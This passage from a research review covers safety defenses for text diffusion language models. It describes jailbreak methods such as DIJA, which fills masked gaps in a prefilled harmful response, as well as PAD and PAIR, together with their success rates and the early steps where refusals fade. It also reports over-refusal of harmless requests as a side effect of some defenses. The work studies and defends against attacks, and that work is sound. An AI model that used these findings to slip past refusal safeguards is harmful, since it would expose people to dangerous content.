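Responses like the second are hard to classify, because they can contain both harmful text and a refusal. The rates in the table come from Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier that may be too lenient. In a check on 100 other responses, it classed 8% as unsafe, while two human evaluators classed 14% and 12% as unsafe.

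### How early the refusal has to come

To vary the step, Wang and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts, some modified by an attack called DIJA. DIJA gives the model a response that already contains harmful text, with masked gaps for the model to fill. DIJA is the counterpart of a prefill for models that can write in any order.

At one chosen step, the researchers looked for a masked position where the model's most likely token was "sorry" or "can't". If they found one, they committed that token immediately, and otherwise they changed nothing. In the base models, this reduced attack success most when done in the very first steps and helped little after about step 8. In the chat versions, attack success was back to its usual level when they intervened at around steps 16 to 32.

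This agrees with the theory of critical windows, which places the choice between a refusal and a leaflet in the first few per cent of generation for a simple masked model. However, the benefit may disappear more slowly than the experiment suggests. As generation proceeds, fewer positions remain masked, and fewer of those are likely to have a refusal word as the top prediction. Some of the late interventions may have failed because there was no refusal word to commit.

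Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, found a similar decline by a different method. They took harmful responses that LLaDA-Base had written to 150 prompts and revealed them one token at a time. At each step, they measured how much the predictions of LLaDA's safety-trained versions differed from those of the base model. The difference was large at first but shrank quickly, whether they revealed the tokens from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Qi and colleagues had used the same measure to show shallow alignment in autoregressive models.

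The random order is the most informative because the first tokens revealed can be anywhere in the response, so their position cannot explain the decline. A more likely cause is the amount of harmful text already in place, since both models tend to continue it once there is enough. If so, the limit of about eight steps is specific to these settings, and a sampler that commits more tokens per step would leave a safeguard fewer steps in which to act.

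### Refusals that disappear before commitment

The chat versions of LLaDA and Dream usually refuse early without an added intervention. To find out why they sometimes fail, Wang and colleagues compiled a list of words that safety training had made more likely in response to harmful prompts. They then tracked those words in the models' predictions for the first 16 positions of safe and unsafe responses.

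| Model and outcome | A refusal word was the top prediction at some point | Model committed a refusal word | Average length of the longest refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe response | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe response | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe response | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe response | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Nearly all the unsafe responses had a refusal signal at some stage, but before the model committed the refusal, other words became more likely at those positions, and the model committed them instead.

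The 98% figure probably overstates how close these responses came to being refusals. LLaDA's list of refusal words includes "but", "information" and "provide", which are also common in helpful answers. The researchers filtered out words that were also frequent in answers to programming tasks, but that filter would not catch every ordinary word. The commitment rates add little, because most safe responses begin with a standard apology and so contain refusal words by definition. The length of the signal is better evidence, since it lasted about three times as long in LLaDA's safe responses as in its unsafe ones, and nearly four times as long in Dream's.

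Wang and colleagues designed a method called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC) to commit the refusal before it fades. It needs no training. During the first eight steps, it examines the first eight positions of the response. Let R be the combined probability of the refusal words at a masked position, and C the combined probability of ten words that signal compliance, such as "sure" and "here". RAEC checks three conditions:

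R ≥ τ

R ≥ C + δ

at least one refusal word is among the K most likely tokens

For LLaDA, τ is 0.00589, δ is 0.001 and K is 10. If all three conditions hold at a position for three consecutive steps, RAEC commits the most likely refusal word there. It can do this at most twice per response.

These thresholds are low. Suppose at the first position the refusal words have a combined probability of 2%, the compliance words 1%, and "The" 60%. If this lasts for three steps, and "sorry" is the most likely refusal word and among the top ten tokens, RAEC writes "sorry" even though "The" is far more likely.

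The next table gives attack success rates for the chat models.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63% | 6.71% | 3.83% | 0.96% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 0.00% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
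| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |

RAEC improved most of the results, but LLaDA did slightly worse on StrongREJECT, by one response out of 313. Several of the improvements are just as small. HarmBench provides firmer evidence because more attacks succeed there without RAEC. On HarmBench, RAEC roughly halved the attack success rates on Dream but left LLaDA vulnerable. RAEC also lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, from 48% to 36% on LLaDA.

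The experiments that vary RAEC's settings are too small to show which settings matter. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests with DIJA, and nearly all the attack success rates fell between 5% and 9%. With a window of only two steps, no position can meet the conditions three times in a row, so RAEC should have had no effect. But attack success was 5%, compared with 8% without RAEC. Unless the researchers also changed another setting, this suggests that a difference of three responses can arise by chance.

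RAEC hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic. Neither test measures over-refusal, so a model could refuse every question about how terrorist groups recruit and keep its scores on both. This is a serious gap in the evidence because RAEC needs so little probability before it writes "sorry".

### Steering early steps and risky positions

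RAEC can only commit a refusal that already appears in the model's predictions. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), which Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) present in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, instead steers the response away from a collection of unsafe texts, usually 500 to 1,000 of them. At each step, it compares the unfinished response with these texts and averages the tokens they contain at each position, giving closer matches more weight. If p is the model's probability for a token and u is its probability according to the unsafe texts, then

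new probability is proportional to p · (p / u)^β

The exponent β depends on how closely the response matches the unsafe texts and on a strength that the developer sets. Suppose the model gives two words a probability of 30% each, while the unsafe texts give them 60% and 10%. With β = 1, the second word becomes six times as likely as the first.

SAD steers the model only during a chosen range of denoising steps. In the researchers' tests, steering during roughly the first quarter worked best. Steering for longer damaged the text without making it safer, and steering that began after the first quarter had little effect. Late steering is weak partly because these models cannot revise a token after committing it, so steering can change only the positions that are still masked. But many positions are usually still masked a quarter of the way through, so late steering probably fails mainly because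 the tokens already in place determine how the model fills in the rest.

On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that were likely to elicit toxic continuations, SAD modestly reduced the share of unsafe responses, from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA-Base and from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a smaller text diffusion model. Steering during the first quarter of LLaDA's 256 steps slowed generation by about 18%, while steering for three quarters of them slowed it by 37%.

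Some purposes call for steering beyond the first quarter. Yusuf and colleagues also used SAD to keep a model from repeating passages of its training data, and steering until three quarters of the way through worked better than stopping halfway. Repetition depends on exact wording, which the model presumably settles later than the general direction of a response.

SAD's effect on jailbreaks depended on the attack. On the chat version of LLaDA, it reduced the success rate of PAD, an attack that exploits the model's ability to write many positions at once, from 45.6% to 29.6%. DIJA's success rate fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. These results are from the settings that worked best, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

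For jailbreak prompts used without either of these attacks, SAD barely changed the attack success rate, from 4.6% to 4.2%, but reduced the share of responses that contained a refusal from 87.4% to 6.6%. Most of the missing refusals must have been replaced by text that the classifier did not count as a successful attack. That text could be a harmless answer, an evasive one or an incoherent one.

Steering every position can also damage text that was never risky. SADDER, a successor that Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Tokens Strike Back*, therefore selects positions as well as steps. It compares the activation h at each position with the average activations for safe and harmful responses, and applies SAD only if

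(h − m) · v > 0

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages, and v is the direction from the safe average to the harmful one. The condition holds when h is closer to the harmful average.

The researchers tested SADDER on LLaDA-Base with 600 unsafe prompts from each of two collections. Another version steered every position during the first 8 of 32 steps, then only the risky positions during the next 8. For comparison, they generated eight complete responses and kept the one with the best safety score. Perplexity in the table was measured on responses to harmless prompts, and lower values mean more fluent text.

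| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.6% | 17.5 | 38.6% | 17.5 |
| SAD at every position | 32.4% | 30.0 | 27.1% | 47.1 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 29.9% | 27.8 |
| SAD, then SADDER | 31.2% | 44.3 | 24.4% | 44.1 |
| Best of eight responses | 19.0% | 19.5 | 18.6% | 19.5 |

Selecting positions clearly protected harmless text, but its effect on safety was mixed. SADDER was safer than SAD on one collection and less safe on the other. On Dream's base model, SAD at every position was safer than SADDER on both collections. Choosing among eight finished responses gave the lowest unsafe rates on LLaDA with little loss of fluency, but required eight times as many model runs.

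On the chat version of Dream, SADDER reduced refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 55.5% to 41.1%, and the version that began with SAD reduced them to 17.9%. But the second version also gave harmful responses to 6.9% of XSTest's unsafe requests, up from none. Neither version protected much against DIJA, which succeeded 82.0% of the time without steering and 77.7% with SADDER. Starting with SAD helped more against PAD, lowering its success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%.

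Some newer text diffusion models start with random tokens instead of masks and can change any token at any step, so a safeguard can correct a word that the model has already written. Chen and Wang's calculations suggest that critical windows are wider with this kind of noise. Yusuf and colleagues checked every position at every step on these models. SADDER reduced unsafe responses from 68.5% to 45.9% on the model UDLM, slightly better than SAD's best result of 47.4%, but SAD was safer than SADDER on another model, Duo, at every strength tested.

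### Training the middle of the response

Retraining can teach a model to refuse at positions where it normally would not, but developers must choose which positions to train. Xie and colleagues chose those in the middle of the response. They had inserted phrases that signal compliance at different positions in LLaDA's responses to 100 harmful questions, and attacks succeeded more often when the phrase appeared later.

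Wang and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from the wording, because Xie and colleagues used an agreeable opening at the front but phrases that assume instructions are already under way in the middle. Wang and colleagues used the same words at every position, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of position.

Xie and colleagues also chose the middle because it is hard for attackers to control. They ran an automated search for text that, when added to a request, would make the model write a chosen phrase. The search succeeded in 33% of attempts when it targeted the first token of the response and 2% when it targeted the 30th. They attribute the difference to LLaDA's tendency to write from left to right.

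Their method, Middle-Token Safety Alignment (MOSA), trains the model to place a refusal and then end the text somewhere between tokens 20 and 60. For each harmful question, the training process picks one refusal and one harmful phrase and computes

reward = best score of the refusal − best score of the harmful phrase

The score is the log-probability of the phrase at a given place, and the best score is the highest in the window. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two GPUs.

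Xie and colleagues also used the same method to train a version of the model on the start of the response instead of the middle. Averaged over eight attacks on AdvBench requests, the attack success rate was 73.3% for the original model, 29.6% after training the start and 6.8% after training the middle (MOSA). When the researchers redirected three of the attacks at the middle tokens, the success rates against MOSA were about 4% to 5%.

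The comparison between the two trained versions is good evidence for intervening in the middle to counter attacks that work through the request. But the refusal may come only after the response has begun to comply. In the leaflet example, the user could receive the first 20 tokens, and possibly as many as 60, before the text ends.

MOSA may also cause over-refusal, because its training data contained only harmful questions. When Wolf and colleagues trained a different model only on harmful prompts, it refused almost half of all ordinary instructions. MOSA's penalty may prevent this, and scores for mathematics, general knowledge and programming fell by at most 2.4 points. But these benchmarks, like the tests of RAEC, do not measure refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

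### Training every position

The middle of the response is hard to reach for someone who can write only the request. But anyone who runs an open model can place text anywhere in the response, as DIJA does, and so could users of a service that lets them leave gaps for the model to fill. A2D, the method by Jeung and colleagues, is meant to work in any decoding order and at any step.

A2D masks a random share of the tokens in a harmful response and trains the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. If the third and ninetieth tokens are masked, for example, the model should predict end-of-text at both. For safe responses, the model learns to restore the original tokens. The masked share ranges from almost none to all of the response, so training covers the partly or fully masked responses that occur at both early and late steps.

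The end-of-text token suits this purpose because the model already uses it to fill the space after short responses. Training LLaDA to produce "the" instead made it almost as resistant to attacks, but it scored 55.7% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 63.2% with the end-of-text token.

The table shows attack success rates for the chat version of LLaDA. The middle column refers to further training on complete refusals.

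| Attack | No further training | Ordinary refusals | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening | 69.6% | 65.8% | 1.9% |
| DIJA | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
| PAIR | 77.5% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| ReNeLLM, which hides the request in another task | 56.5% | 41.7% | 16.7% |

A2D was most effective against attacks that supply part of the response, the case its training imitates. In a more extreme test, the researchers supplied a harmful response with only one sentence missing, and the attack success rate was close to zero on all three models they tried.

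They also had the models write in five different orders. In every order, DIJA succeeded against LLaDA with A2D at most 1.3% of the time. PAIR was more sensitive to the order, succeeding 8.8% of the time when the model wrote from right to left and 22.5% when it wrote from left to right. Safety with A2D therefore still depends somewhat on the order, and the weakest result is for left to right, the direction in which these models tend to write.

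A2D's measured side effects were small. With A2D, the models refused none of the harmless XSTest requests. On 70 long harmless requests that look dangerous, LLaDA answered 47.1%, down from 55.7%, while LLaDA 1.5 answered 54.3%, up from 45.7%. Each change is only six requests, and the two go in opposite directions, so they do not show a consistent effect.

With A2D, a system can also stop a response before the model has written anything. After the first prediction, the system checks the probability of the end-of-text token at the leftmost masked position. It doesn't check later positions because a short harmless answer such as "okay" would leave them empty too. On LLaDA 1.5, stopping whenever this probability exceeded 0.9 made refusals of harmful requests six times faster, but it also led the system to refuse 1.6% of harmless XSTest requests.

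### Why the methods act in different places

Where to intervene depends partly on whether developers can retrain the model. RAEC and SAD leave the weights unchanged, so they must alter the predictions before the committed tokens determine the outcome. MOSA and A2D retrain the model, so they can teach it to stop after a harmful response has begun, much as recovery training does for autoregressive models.

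MOSA and A2D differ mostly because they assume different attackers. If attackers control only the request, they will concentrate on the start of the response, where a few words have the most influence. The middle can then be a good place for a refusal, even though it has less influence on the rest of the text. If attackers can write anywhere in the response, training at every position makes more sense.

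The test conditions differ too much for the published attack success rates to show which method is safest. Before any safeguard was added, DIJA succeeded on 40.5% of HarmBench requests against the chat version of LLaDA in tests by Wang and colleagues, and on 82.9% in tests by Jeung and colleagues. RAEC lowered the first rate to 34.0%, and A2D lowered the second to 1.3%, a much larger reduction.
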